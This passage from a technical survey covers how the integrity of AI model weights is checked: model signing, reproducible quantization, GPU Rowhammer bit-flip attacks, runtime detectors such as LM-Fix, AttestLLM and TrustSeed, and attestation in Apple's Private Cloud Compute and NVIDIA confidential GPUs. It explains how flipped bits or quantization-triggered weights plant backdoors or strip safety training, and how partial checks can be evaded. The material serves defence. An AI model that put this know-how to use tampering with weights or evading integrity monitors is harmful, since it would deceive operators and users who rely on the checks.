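Checking at every load therefore looks practical, even for the largest models. Checking continuously is harder to justify. Storage that did nothing else could read a 1 TB model 432 times a day, and a change made just after the check had read that part of the file could still go unnoticed for about 200 seconds. An hourly check would use about 6% of the storage's time, but a change could go unnoticed for up to about an hour. Either schedule would cover only the files on disk, so it would miss changes to the copy in memory, such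 as the bits flipped in the GPUHammer attack.

In practice, a check described as "at load" may happen only at download. Kliukovkin notes that on Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, the step that fetches the model does not run again when only the main serving program restarts. The program then reloads the files without rechecking them, though other software sharing the storage might have changed them since. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it from disk into memory.

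### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalog, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It started a month before version 1.0 came out and describes itself as the first major hub to sign its models. The catalog includes NVIDIA's packaged versions of other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. For those, the signature is evidence of what NVIDIA published, not of what the original company released. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says that its packaged model servers automatically compare checksums (hashes for detecting changed files), but customers have to check the signature themselves, in a separate procedure.

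OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) says that the partners integrated OMS into Google's Kaggle, but it also calls the work a prototype and an experiment, which is less than some descriptions suggest. In that design, Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, and shows visitors whether the signature is valid. This would help someone tell a real Meta upload from an impostor's.

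Hugging Face, where most open-weight developers publish, documented no comparable feature in mid-2026. The security menu on its *Malware Scanning* page lists scans for malware and leaked secrets, and signed commits, which tie an individual change to a person's key. It does not list model signing. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) records that in June 2026 the company added a way for automated systems to publish models without storing a password-like token. This makes it harder to steal a publishing account, but it gives the downloader no signature to check.

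Hugging Face users can compare their files with the hub's checksums. This detects a damaged download or a later edit to the local copy, but not a model that an intruder has replaced on the hub along with its checksum.

Developers can still upload their own signature files. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under an IBM identity, although IBM's *Signature verification* page calls the feature experimental. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Mistral and Meta do not seem to have publicly announced that they do the same.

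Signatures only protect models if someone checks them, and adoption of checking lags behind adoption of signing. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcement on the serving side was still manual. When a model comes as loose files, KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, loads whatever the storage service returns. KServe can already decrypt a model inside a TEE, and an owner can restrict decryption keys to machines that pass attestation. This controls who can read the weights but doesn't verify that they are the approved ones.

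Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check signatures itself and not start the service if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature file. The rule would also let that attacker stop the service from starting, but Kliukovkin considers this the right tradeoff. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he wrote.

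### Tampering that leaves the signature valid

A model corrupted before signing still passes verification, so Google says in its post on the launch that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training system. CoSAI advises developers to sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. NVIDIA describes signing a model just before publication, after optimizing and packaging it, so that signature alone would not reveal tampering during those steps.

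When a service signs on a user's behalf, stolen login credentials can be as useful to an attacker as a stolen signing key. Nesbitt (2026) observes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a software release pushed with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version of the model, perhaps one with a known weakness, and its signature will still be valid. The attacker could also swap in a different model by the same developer. His proposal deals with the second attack by checking the model's name and, where available, its version, but he leaves open how a server should know which version is the latest.

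Identical weights can also behave differently on different hardware, so matching hashes do not guarantee matching answers.

### Quantized copies

Many people who run open-weight models on their own computers use a quantized copy, usually made by a third party, instead of the files the developer released. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This changes almost every byte, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Fine-tuning also produces new files that need a new signature.

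The third party can sign the copy, but this shows only who made it. To confirm that it came from the original weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, published enough information to do this. They excluded two that contained no weight file. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion.

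The zero is partly due to the format, which has no field for the software environment that produced the file. It does not mean that anyone tampered with the models, or even that they can't be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. When they also supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, 7 of 8 files matched exactly on x86 processors (Intel and AMD) and 5 of 8 on Arm processors.

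The compiler setting matters because processors can round intermediate results differently, which changes some of the stored numbers. Liu and Tsai found one setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested. This setting worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.06%, but it is not the default in llama.cpp, the program most people use for this conversion.

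Another approach is to allow small differences. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that whoever quantizes a model sign a record containing the hashes of the original and quantized versions and the size of the error in each layer, so that users can reject copies with suspiciously large errors. This was one author's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, and this version expired in October 2026. The approach may miss small, targeted edits, since one evaded Liu and Tsai's own statistical test in their experiments. They therefore prefer exact recomputation.

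Even exact recomputation fails if an attacker has prepared the original weights to behave normally at full precision and maliciously once quantized. The person doing the conversion could follow every step honestly, and anyone who repeated it would get the same malicious file. Sharif cites research in which this attack succeeded 88.7% of the time.

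## GPUHammer and changes to weights in memory

Signatures on model files do not protect the copy of the weights that a server loads into memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that another user of the same GPU can damage that copy.

GPUHammer uses Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips that lets a program change bits it has no permission to write to. Researchers had studied Rowhammer in the memory of ordinary processors since 2014, but nobody had demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU. GPUHammer demonstrated it on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The paper assumes that two customers take turns using the card, as some cloud companies allow, and that the attacker has only an ordinary customer's rights.

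The GPUHammer attack could flip only eight bits across the four sections of memory tested. But a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models to below 1%, in the worst case from 80% to 0.1%.

### How one bit can ruin a model

The attack worked on weights stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent E and ten hold a fraction F:

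weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

A weight of about 0.02 has E = 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11001, which is 25. This makes the weight 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as large, or about 1,311. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change the weight by only 0.000015.

Each layer of a model adds up many products of weights and inputs. If one product is tens of thousands of times too large, it dominates the sum, and every later layer depends on that sum. The image models had to choose among 1,000 categories, so an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than random guessing.

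Language models can fail in the same way. In *TrustSeed*, Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) flipped one bit of GPT-2 Medium, chosen to do the most damage, and the model's perplexity rose from 37.7 to about 7 × 10⁴⁴. In RoBERTa, another small language model, three flips cut accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative from 94% to 50%, which is again chance.

A weight stored as an 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping one bit can change it by at most about half its range. This makes quantized models somewhat less fragile, although the scale factors stored with the integers are often floating-point numbers, which do have exponents.

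### Error-correcting memory and the attacks of 2026

The Toronto team told NVIDIA about its finding in January 2025. In July the company confirmed it and advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, as SecurityWeek reported. ECC stores extra bits with each block of data so that the memory can repair any single flipped bit and detect two. It would have repaired every flip the team found.

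On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow AI models by up to 10%. Some companies evidently prefer to avoid these drawbacks. *GPUBreach* (2026) mentions two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

Four more attacks followed in 2026. They are more serious than corrupting a model, because each lets an ordinary user's program take control of the computer that hosts the GPU. The IOMMU in the table is a hardware feature that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can access.

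| Attack | Hardware where researchers showed it | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer (April) | RTX A6000 | Control of the host if the IOMMU is off | ECC |
| GeForge (April) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Control of the host if the IOMMU is off | ECC, where the card supports it |
| GPUBreach (April) | RTX A6000 | Control of the host even with the IOMMU on | ECC |
| GPUThor (August) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Crashes, silent corruption and control of the host, even with ECC on | ECC together with the IOMMU, error monitoring and limits on sharing |

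The weakness seems to affect more than one card. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory in the spring and found most of them vulnerable, but they could not compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) matters most here because it defeats error-correcting code (ECC), the remedy that NVIDIA had recommended. Running the attack for a day on an A6000 with ECC on caused roughly one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. When three bits flip in the same block, ECC can "repair" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

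The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* warns that this could leave a wrong weight that nobody will find. That is possible but was rare in the team's tests. With ECC off, they counted 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards. The Next Web also reports that the takeover works on all four cards with ECC on. Lin and colleagues tested only the A6000 with it on, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that gave no option to enable it.

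Most large AI models run on data-center GPUs with a different type of memory, HBM. The Toronto researchers found no bit flips on the two HBM cards they tested, an A100 in 2025 and an A30 in 2026. They also found none on several newer cards, including the L4, L40 and RTX 4090. The GPUThor team warns that the A100's error correction has the same weakness against triple flips, but this would matter only if someone found a way to cause them on that card.

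NVIDIA published new guidance in August. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, the company advises customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together rather than rely on ECC alone, to review who shares their GPUs, and to choose data-center products where they need more assurance. A driver update cannot fix the problem. A full fix would need stronger error correction or better protection built into the memory itself.

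NVIDIA also advises customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, which is an easy way to detect an attack. A sudden rise in corrected errors suggests that someone is attacking the card. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent triple flip does not trigger the card's procedure for retiring damaged memory.

### What the model's answers do not reveal

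An operator would soon notice a model whose accuracy had fallen to 0.1%. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If a bit flip lowered accuracy on some task from 90% to 89%, an operator who knew the old figure exactly would still need about 7,000 graded answers to have a good chance of distinguishing the drop from random variation.

Some changes barely affect ordinary answers. Alsharkawy and colleagues planted backdoors in three small language models, so that a secret trigger in the input produced the answer the attacker wanted. The triggers worked every time, and accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks in which flipping 5 to 25 bits made a model ignore its safety training. An operator who watched only harmless conversations might see nothing wrong with such a model.

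A changed weight usually alters the model's intermediate results slightly, even when the model still chooses the same word. Several research groups have therefore built detectors that check these results, or the weights themselves, while a model is in use.

### LM-Fix

Tahmasivand and colleagues, most of them at George Mason University, test the model with an input whose exact result they already know:

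1. Before deployment, the operator runs a fixed test input, typically 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), through the clean model. The operator stores the numbers that come out of the last layer, before the software picks a word at random.
2. In service, the server writes its reply to a user but holds it back while it runs the same test input again.
3. It compares the new numbers with the stored ones. If they match exactly, the user gets the reply.
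4. If they differ, the server clears its cache and repeats the test, in case the fault was only there. If the mismatch remains, it looks for the damaged layer and then for the damaged weights within it.
5. It calculates the original values from spare data that it keeps for this purpose, and then answers the user's question again with the repaired model.

The operator can also run the test every few minutes instead of with every reply. The reference numbers take up less than a kilobyte. The spare data for repairs takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's size, but in the team's tests it made recovery more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model.

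The team tested LM-Fix on ten language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using a single A100. They flipped one random bit at a time in software, half a million times per model. With the 200-token test, the detection rate ranged from 91.1% for Llama 2 13B to 99.8% for Phi 4 mini. The abstract's figure of more than 94% is correct for the average, but five of the ten models fell below that figure. Checking every reply increased running time by 1% to 7.7%.

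LM-Fix caught far more flips when the test was longer. It caught between 8% and 48% of them with a single token, and at least 96.8% on every model with 1,000 tokens. The added time rose to as much as 28.9% with the longer test.

Most of the flips it missed were in the lowest-order bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Tahmasivand and colleagues call these flips safe. That is reasonable for accidental faults but less certain for a deliberate attack, because perplexity is an average over ordinary text and may not reveal a change that matters only for rare inputs. The team did test two published attacks that target safety training on one model with 3 billion parameters, and detected every variant.

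They report no false alarm rate. It should be close to zero on one machine that always does the arithmetic in the same order. But the comparison has to be exact, so any harmless difference in rounding would raise an alarm.

### AttestLLM

LM-Fix runs on the machine it is checking, so an intruder who controls that machine could disable it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, put the check inside a TEE. They designed it to help makers of phones and similar devices stop resellers from replacing the built-in model.

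The method depends on a watermark, a hidden pattern that the maker adds to the model before shipping it. The maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer, when given certain secret inputs, produces numbers that decode to a signature for that device. The model then runs in the ordinary part of the processor, and the check works like this:

1. After every 100 tokens the model generates (the interval is adjustable), a timer inside the TEE starts a check.
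2. The TEE picks a few layers at random, and the device copies them into the TEE's protected memory.
3. The TEE runs each layer on its secret input and decodes the signature.
4. If every signature is perfect, the model continues. If one is wrong, or the layers do not arrive in time, the device stops the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, each in 4-bit and 8-bit versions, on a small ARM board with 16 GB of memory. Every genuine model passed the check and every unmarked one failed. Checking added 8% to 9% to the time per token and about 7% to the energy used. Running the whole model inside the TEE would also have protected it, but would have made it five to seven times slower.

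Since each check covers only some layers, an attacker who changes a few of them may escape for a while. If a model has M layers, the attacker has changed t of them and the TEE checks k, then the chance of escaping r checks is

P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and the TEE checks four at a time. If the attacker changes four layers, they have a 61% chance of escaping one check but only a 0.7% chance of escaping ten, which is what a 1,000-token conversation involves. Zhang and colleagues present this as strong protection. For a change to a single layer, however, the same formula gives an 89% chance of escaping one check and 31% for ten. It would take about 40 checks, or 4,000 tokens, to bring the chance below 1%.

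Those figures also hold only if the change spoils the layer's watermark. When the team retrained four of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, all four failed the check, but the team did not test single bit flips. A flipped exponent bit might well spoil the signature, but a small change could leave it readable, because a useful watermark has to survive some disturbance.

AttestLLM also monitors for programs that write to the memory pages holding the model. It would probably miss a Rowhammer flip, which is not an ordinary write. The design depends on a trustworthy operating system, so it does not cover takeovers like those in the 2026 attacks. It is better suited to detecting a replaced model than a damaged one.

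### TrustSeed

Alsharkawy and colleagues also use a TEE, but their protocol tests the whole model at once and sends the result to a remote verifier. They had in mind a company with many devices in the field, such as chatbots in shops. The company acts as the verifier and keeps a clean copy of the model.

With a fixed test, someone who had tampered with the device could send back an answer prepared on a clean copy. TrustSeed prevents this, much as a nonce does in remote attestation, by changing the model a little for every test:

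1. The verifier sends the device one random token and a secret seed, a number from which a program can derive a series of random-looking choices. Only the device's TEE can read the seed.
2. The TEE uses the seed to select some of the weights and change them temporarily. The verifier makes the same changes to its clean copy.
3. The device runs the altered model once on the token. The TEE hashes the numbers from the last hidden layer together with the output probabilities, and signs the result.
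4. The verifier does the same calculation on its own copy and compares the two hashes, while the TEE restores the device's weights.

The seeded changes are relative, so they shift a tampered weight without correcting it. In the team's experiments, changing about 700 weights was enough to make the results practically impossible to guess.

In 1,000 trials on RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, TrustSeed caught about 70% of single random bit flips, even though the team flipped only the most significant bit of each chosen weight. Detection reached 100% at seven flips. The abstract's claim that TrustSeed reliably detects even single-bit changes is therefore too generous. TrustSeed did catch all the deliberate attacks the team tried, including the single damaging flip in GPT-2 Medium and a backdoor that changed 2% of the weights in GPT-2 XL.

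The paper gives no false-alarm rate for TrustSeed either. False alarms could be a problem, since the device and the verifier must get identical hashes. If they use different chips, a difference in rounding would be enough to make an intact model fail.

Each check requires one run of the model, plus a little time to change and restore the weights. On two small NVIDIA boards and a desktop computer, Alsharkawy and colleagues found that hashing the entire model took 7 to 127 times as long.

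### From small models to large servers

The largest model in the TrustSeed tests was GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is small by current standards. AttestLLM's results come from a board comparable to a phone. LM-Fix ran on a data-center GPU, but every model in its tests fit on one card. Large services spread a model over many GPUs and process many users' requests together, and the size of each batch can change the order of the arithmetic. An exact comparison would then raise false alarms unless the test followed a fixed procedure.

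A more basic problem is that many of the largest recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only a small part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 specialized blocks in most layers and sends each token to eight of them. A one-token test like TrustSeed's would leave about 97% of these blocks unused, so it could not detect a change in them. A 200-token test would use more of them, but not necessarily all, so the operator would have to design test inputs that reach every block.

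Hashing all the weights avoids this problem because it catches any flip present at the time of the scan. Tahmasivand and colleagues and Alsharkawy and colleagues reject it for large models because of the computation it requires. That is a fair objection to hashing with every reply, but a weak one to hashing every few minutes.

At Gan and Ghodsi's best speed for hashing on the GPU, a card would take a little over a second to hash 80 GB of weights. Hashing them every minute would use about 2% of the GPU's time, and every ten minutes about 0.2%. A bigger model need not take longer, because each GPU can hash its own share at the same time.

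In the slowest result in the TrustSeed paper, hashing took 127 times as long as a check that consists mainly of processing one token. That is about as long as a model takes to write a short paragraph, so even this result is less alarming than it looks.

An attack can go undetected between periodic scans. The Next Web reports that GPUThor shortened a complete takeover from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. Tahmasivand and colleagues' argument that long intervals are safe is therefore out of date, because it relied on the original GPUHammer attack needing about 30 hours for each section of memory. A damaged weight normally stays damaged until the server reloads it, so the next scan would still find it, but some users would already have received answers from the altered model. An intruder who had taken over the host in the meantime could also change the scanner or its stored hashes, unless both were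 kept somewhere the host could not reach.

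## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: attestation with a public log

Hashes and signatures help a company check its own servers, but a customer needs evidence from the running machine and a trustworthy list to compare it with. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which has hundreds of millions of users, to provide both.

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models too large for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple announced it in June 2024 and released it that October. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that a Mac proofread text by itself but sent emails to PCC for summarizing. The device makes this choice without notifying its owner. Apple's main aim was to keep users' requests private from everyone, including Apple itself. That privacy depends on the software running on the servers, so Apple also had to give users a way to detect changes to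 it.

### One request, from phone to server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 description of the design, explains what happens to a request:

1. Before a server (Apple calls it a node) enters service, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, seals it and checks it again at the data center. Apple then certifies keys tied to the node's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that iPhones also have.
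2. The node measures its software and can run only code on a list that Apple has signed for that particular node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running.
3. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. In place of a user name, it sends a single-use token that proves it may use the service without identifying the user.
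4. Apple's load balancer, which spreads the work over many servers, offers the phone a small group of nodes. The phone receives an attestation for each one, containing the node's measurements.
5. The phone checks the nodes' certificates and compares their measurements with a public log of PCC releases. It rejects any node whose software is not in the log.
6. The phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can read it. A node decrypts it, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

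The phone is therefore the verifier, and it sends no private data until it has finished checking. The attestation must also include the node's encryption key. Otherwise, as Mortensen (2025) points out in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, a server could present a valid attestation and have the phone encrypt its request for a different machine. Mortensen founded a company that sells a similar service.

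### The attackers Apple had in mind

Apple's own staff are among the main threats PCC is designed to guard against. Administrators of ordinary cloud services can log in to a running server to fix a fault, but PCC nodes have no remote login, no debugging mode and no general-purpose logging, even for emergencies. This also stops criminals who steal an administrator's password.

Apple also considers a skilled attacker who gets physical access to a node and defeats some of its hardware protections. The design cannot rule this out, so it limits what the attacker gains. Each phone encrypts its request for only a few nodes, and the load balancer has no information identifying the user. An attacker who controlled a single node could not steer a chosen person's requests to it, but could read the requests that happened to arrive there and presumably alter the answers.

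### Why a public log discourages secret changes

Without the log, phones would accept a second version of the software, perhaps one missing a safety filter, if Apple or an insider got it signed.

The log lists the measurements of every release. Apple can add entries, but it cannot alter or remove one without detection. Phones won't send data to a release that isn't in the log, so anyone who wants a modified release to receive data from phones must add it to the log, where everyone can see that a new release exists.

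Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates are already out. A bad release could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, although its hash would be in the log from the start. The log does not prevent secret changes, but it makes them risky if somebody examines the releases.

The log is a *Merkle tree*, in which a computer combines hashes in pairs until only one remains, called the root. The toy rule from the example of measured boot can stand in for a real hash function: multiply the left value by 3, add the right value and keep the last two digits. If four releases have the hashes 12, 45, 7 and 30, then

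left pair: 3 × 12 + 45 = 81
right pair: 3 × 7 + 30 = 51
root: 3 × 81 + 51 = 294, which becomes 94

The log's operator signs the root. To confirm that the fourth release is in the log, a phone needs only the signed root and the values 7 and 81, which let it repeat the calculation. For a log with a million entries, it would need about 20 values.

Suppose the operator wants to give one person, Bob, a modified fourth release with the hash 31, while Alice and everyone else see the normal log. Bob's phone will accept the release only if it appears in the log, so the operator has to show him a different log. In Bob's log, the right pair hashes to 52 and the root is 95. Alice has a statement signed by the operator that the root of the four-entry log is 94, and Bob has one that it is 95. An honest log has only one root at each length, so if Alice and Bob compare these statements, they have proof of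 the deception.

The trick also fails if Bob looks later, when his log has a fifth entry with the hash 60. His root is then 3 × 95 + 60 = 345, which the toy rule shortens to 45. Alice can ask for proof that her four entries are the beginning of Bob's log. To fake that proof, the operator would need a fifth value that turns her root of 94 into 45. With the toy rule, 63 would work, but as in measured boot, a real hash function makes such a value impractical to find.

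All this depends on Bob making a comparison that he has no particular reason to make. Apple's research tools can check the log's consistency, and Apple devices keep a report of transparency data that their owners can inspect. A stronger solution is to have independent organizations, called witnesses, co-sign each root after checking that it extends the previous one. If phones accepted only co-signed roots, the operator would have to deceive the witnesses too, or get their help.

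In an October 2024 Hacker News discussion of *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a user called kfreds praised the system but asked Apple to add such co-signatures. Apple does not seem to have replied publicly. In another comment, kfreds defended PCC against the charge that it was "all smoke and mirrors", arguing that attestation and public logs have real benefits, especially together.

### What researchers can inspect, and what they have found

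Apple publishes the binaries (compiled programs) that its nodes run, including the firmware that starts them. It also publishes the source code of some security-critical parts, including the program on the user's device that checks attestations. The license limits how this source code can be used.

Researchers can run the node software on their own Macs in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, this software differs only slightly from the production version. A researcher can start any release, modify it and watch how it handles requests with demonstration models.

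Apple also pays for reports of flaws. The top reward is $1 million, for a remote attack that can run any code with any privileges. Apple pays up to $100,000 for an attack from a privileged network position that can run code the attestation does not cover.

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices, which means working out what it does from the finished program. They found that iPhones and Macs do use the protocol that Apple describes. However, the servers handled the access tokens less strictly than the documentation suggested:

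- A "one-time" token worked between two and five times.
- The servers accepted tokens taken from another device, although Apple's documentation said they checked that a user's short-lived and long-lived tokens belonged together.
- The servers accepted a long-lived token after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros.

None of these flaws let the team read other people's requests or change a node's software. But the third shows the risk of relying on source code, because Apple's published code contains the signature check, while the live service behaved as if the check were switched off. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

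PCC also lacks reproducible builds. Outsiders cannot compile Apple's source code and get the exact binary that Apple publishes, so they can't confirm that the binary was built from that source. They have to study the binary instead, which is slower and makes it easier to miss something.

### Whether the measurements cover the model

Apple promises to log the measurements of "all code running on PCC". For the model, it states only that weights and other model files have the same integrity protection as code. This should stop someone from altering the files on a node, but it does not guarantee that the public log identifies which weights the node is using.

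Apple's Security Guide, the technical manual for PCC, has a chapter on settings and files that can change how a node behaves after it has started, according to a copy of the guide's contents recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies. The chapter's summary mentions "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets", which suggests that Apple can change some things without restarting a node, and perhaps without a new log entry. It is unclear from the summary whether these properties and assets include weights, system prompts or safety filters, so a matching measurement may not cover all three.

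The user's device supplies some of the instructions, because its request includes a prompt and the name of the desired model. Dittmar and colleagues changed the system prompt in their own requests. If Apple changed the instructions on the device, the server's measurements would stay the same. An edit to a prompt stored on the server would change the measurements only if Apple included that prompt in them.

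Dittmar and colleagues also checked whether Apple had changed its model during their tests, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026, by repeating some of their requests. They got the same results. This is reasonable evidence that the model had not changed much, but it comes from the model's behavior and not from the attestation.

A logged release can still do something users would object to. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, studied this problem for Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends raw photographs to PCC to certify that they are genuine. They simulated two servers and put both servers' measurements in a mock log. One server processed each photograph and kept nothing, while the other returned the same picture but secretly kept part of a *gradient*, the set of adjustments a model would make to learn from that photograph.

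That was enough to recover the image. In the first layer of the small network they used, each neuron's gradients obey

weight gradient = bias gradient × x

where x is the list of pixel values, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back x. The server kept about 48 kilobytes per photograph, which reproduced a 64 × 64-pixel version almost perfectly. On 27 photographs, both servers passed every check and returned identical files. The dishonest one was at most about 2 milliseconds slower.

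Husain and Nguyen had approved both servers in advance, so both were certain to pass, and they do not claim that Apple keeps such data. Their experiment is more useful for showing how little a user might notice. It also supports their recommendation that reviewers examine a release's weights, settings and permissions as well as its programs.

### Who controls the keys

Apple issues the certificates behind the attestations. In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* that attestation can give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a similar system on widely available hardware, likewise objects that the service's operator and its root of trust are essentially the same party.

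Apple could deliberately certify a key that it held outside any genuine node and use it to forge reports that list a published release. The forgery would not show up in the log. Carelessness could have a similar effect, as in Mortensen's hypothetical example of a manufacturer that generates keys insecurely or uses the same key on every machine.

According to Apple's 2024 description, several teams cross-check each node before Apple certifies it, and an outside observer monitors the process. This makes secret forgery harder, but users have to rely on Apple's account of what the observer saw.

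Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking, and a future update could weaken the check. Researchers might well notice, since they can examine that software too. PCC protects users much better against a rogue employee than against Apple itself deciding to deceive them.

### Google's servers and Google's own version

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company worked with Google to build its latest models, using the technology behind Gemini. The most demanding tasks now run in Google Cloud on hardware that includes NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with a built-in TEE, and Google's Titan security chip. MacTechNews's *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* reports that Apple executives told reporters the new Siri does not use the model infrastructure that serves Google's own customers.

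The new arrangement partly addresses the criticism about keys, though Apple still decides which software its devices trust. For components that could leak users' data, attestation now relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who subverted only one vendor's keys should fail. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system, to make it harder to add a tampered machine undetected.

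Apple described both measures as part of PCC on Google Cloud, not as changes to the nodes in its own data centers. It said the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. Husain and Nguyen accept that using several vendors makes it harder for any one of them to compromise the hardware, but they point out that users must now trust more companies' chips and firmware.

The phone does not necessarily check every machine that handles its request. Apple expanded the Security Guide on 7 July, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), and the new contents list includes transitive trust, in which one node checks the attestations of others on the phone's behalf. The user therefore relies on the first node's software to check them properly.

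Google's equivalent of PCC, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on chips that Google designs. For the first release, Google relied on an outside auditor to validate the design and planned to add more attestation and transparency later. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 21 person-days reviewing the architecture, another 20 on encryption and attestation between Google's servers, and 44 on components that included the relay and a log system.

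Professional auditors can see internal details that volunteers examining Apple's system may not. But an audit only describes the system at the time of the audit, and Google could change it the following week. Apple's phones check for a logged release before they send a request, so a later change to the measured software would at least leave a public record.

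## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs: attestation on rented hardware

Apple designs its own servers for Private Cloud Compute, but many AI companies rent computers from a cloud company, and some of their customers want a model installed in their own data centers. In both cases, the owner of the weights has to check a machine that someone else controls. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have supported such checks since the H100 through a feature called confidential computing, which extends the CPU's TEE to the GPU.

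Attestation can prevent some changes as well as detect them. The owner keeps the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine that matches the approved configuration, so a server with altered serving code should be unable to load the model.

### Three parties that do not trust one another

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide, distinguishes three parties. The model owner has the weights, the data owner sends prompts, and the service provider runs the computers. Each treats the other two as possible attackers. The guide assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

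NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes a similar division. It trusts the platform's operator to keep the machines running and to launch the software correctly, but not with unencrypted weights, keys or decrypted memory. Attestation can't prevent an operator from switching the machine off.

The guide is mainly about secrecy, but the model owner also has to confirm that the program opening the weights is the one it authorized. This is harder with a GPU because it is a separate chip, and the host could read or alter data sent to it. If the GPU has no TEE, a designer can give the processor's TEE exclusive access to it, but the data then travels unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure. A chip with its own TEE could in principle decrypt the weights by itself, but NVIDIA's GPUs also need a TEE on the processor, so the weights pass through both.

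### From the processor's report to the decryption key

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how the GPU's part works from experiments, NVIDIA's patents and the published portions of its code. Combined with the key release that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the process looks like this:

1. The processor, made by Intel or AMD, starts a confidential virtual machine. This behaves like a separate computer inside the processor's TEE. The processor measures the software in it and can sign a report of the result.
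2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys for the data that passes between them.
3. The GPU signs its own report, with measurements of its firmware and settings. The signing key comes from a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture, mixed with measurements of the firmware.
4. A verifier checks the GPU's certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
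5. The virtual machine sends the evidence to the key service, together with a temporary public key.
6. If the processor's and the GPU's reports both match the policy, the key service encrypts the decryption key with that public key. Only this virtual machine can then read it and open the weights.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, part of its reference design for running private models on other people's machines, also requires a fresh nonce and a system that "fails closed", meaning a failed check produces no key.

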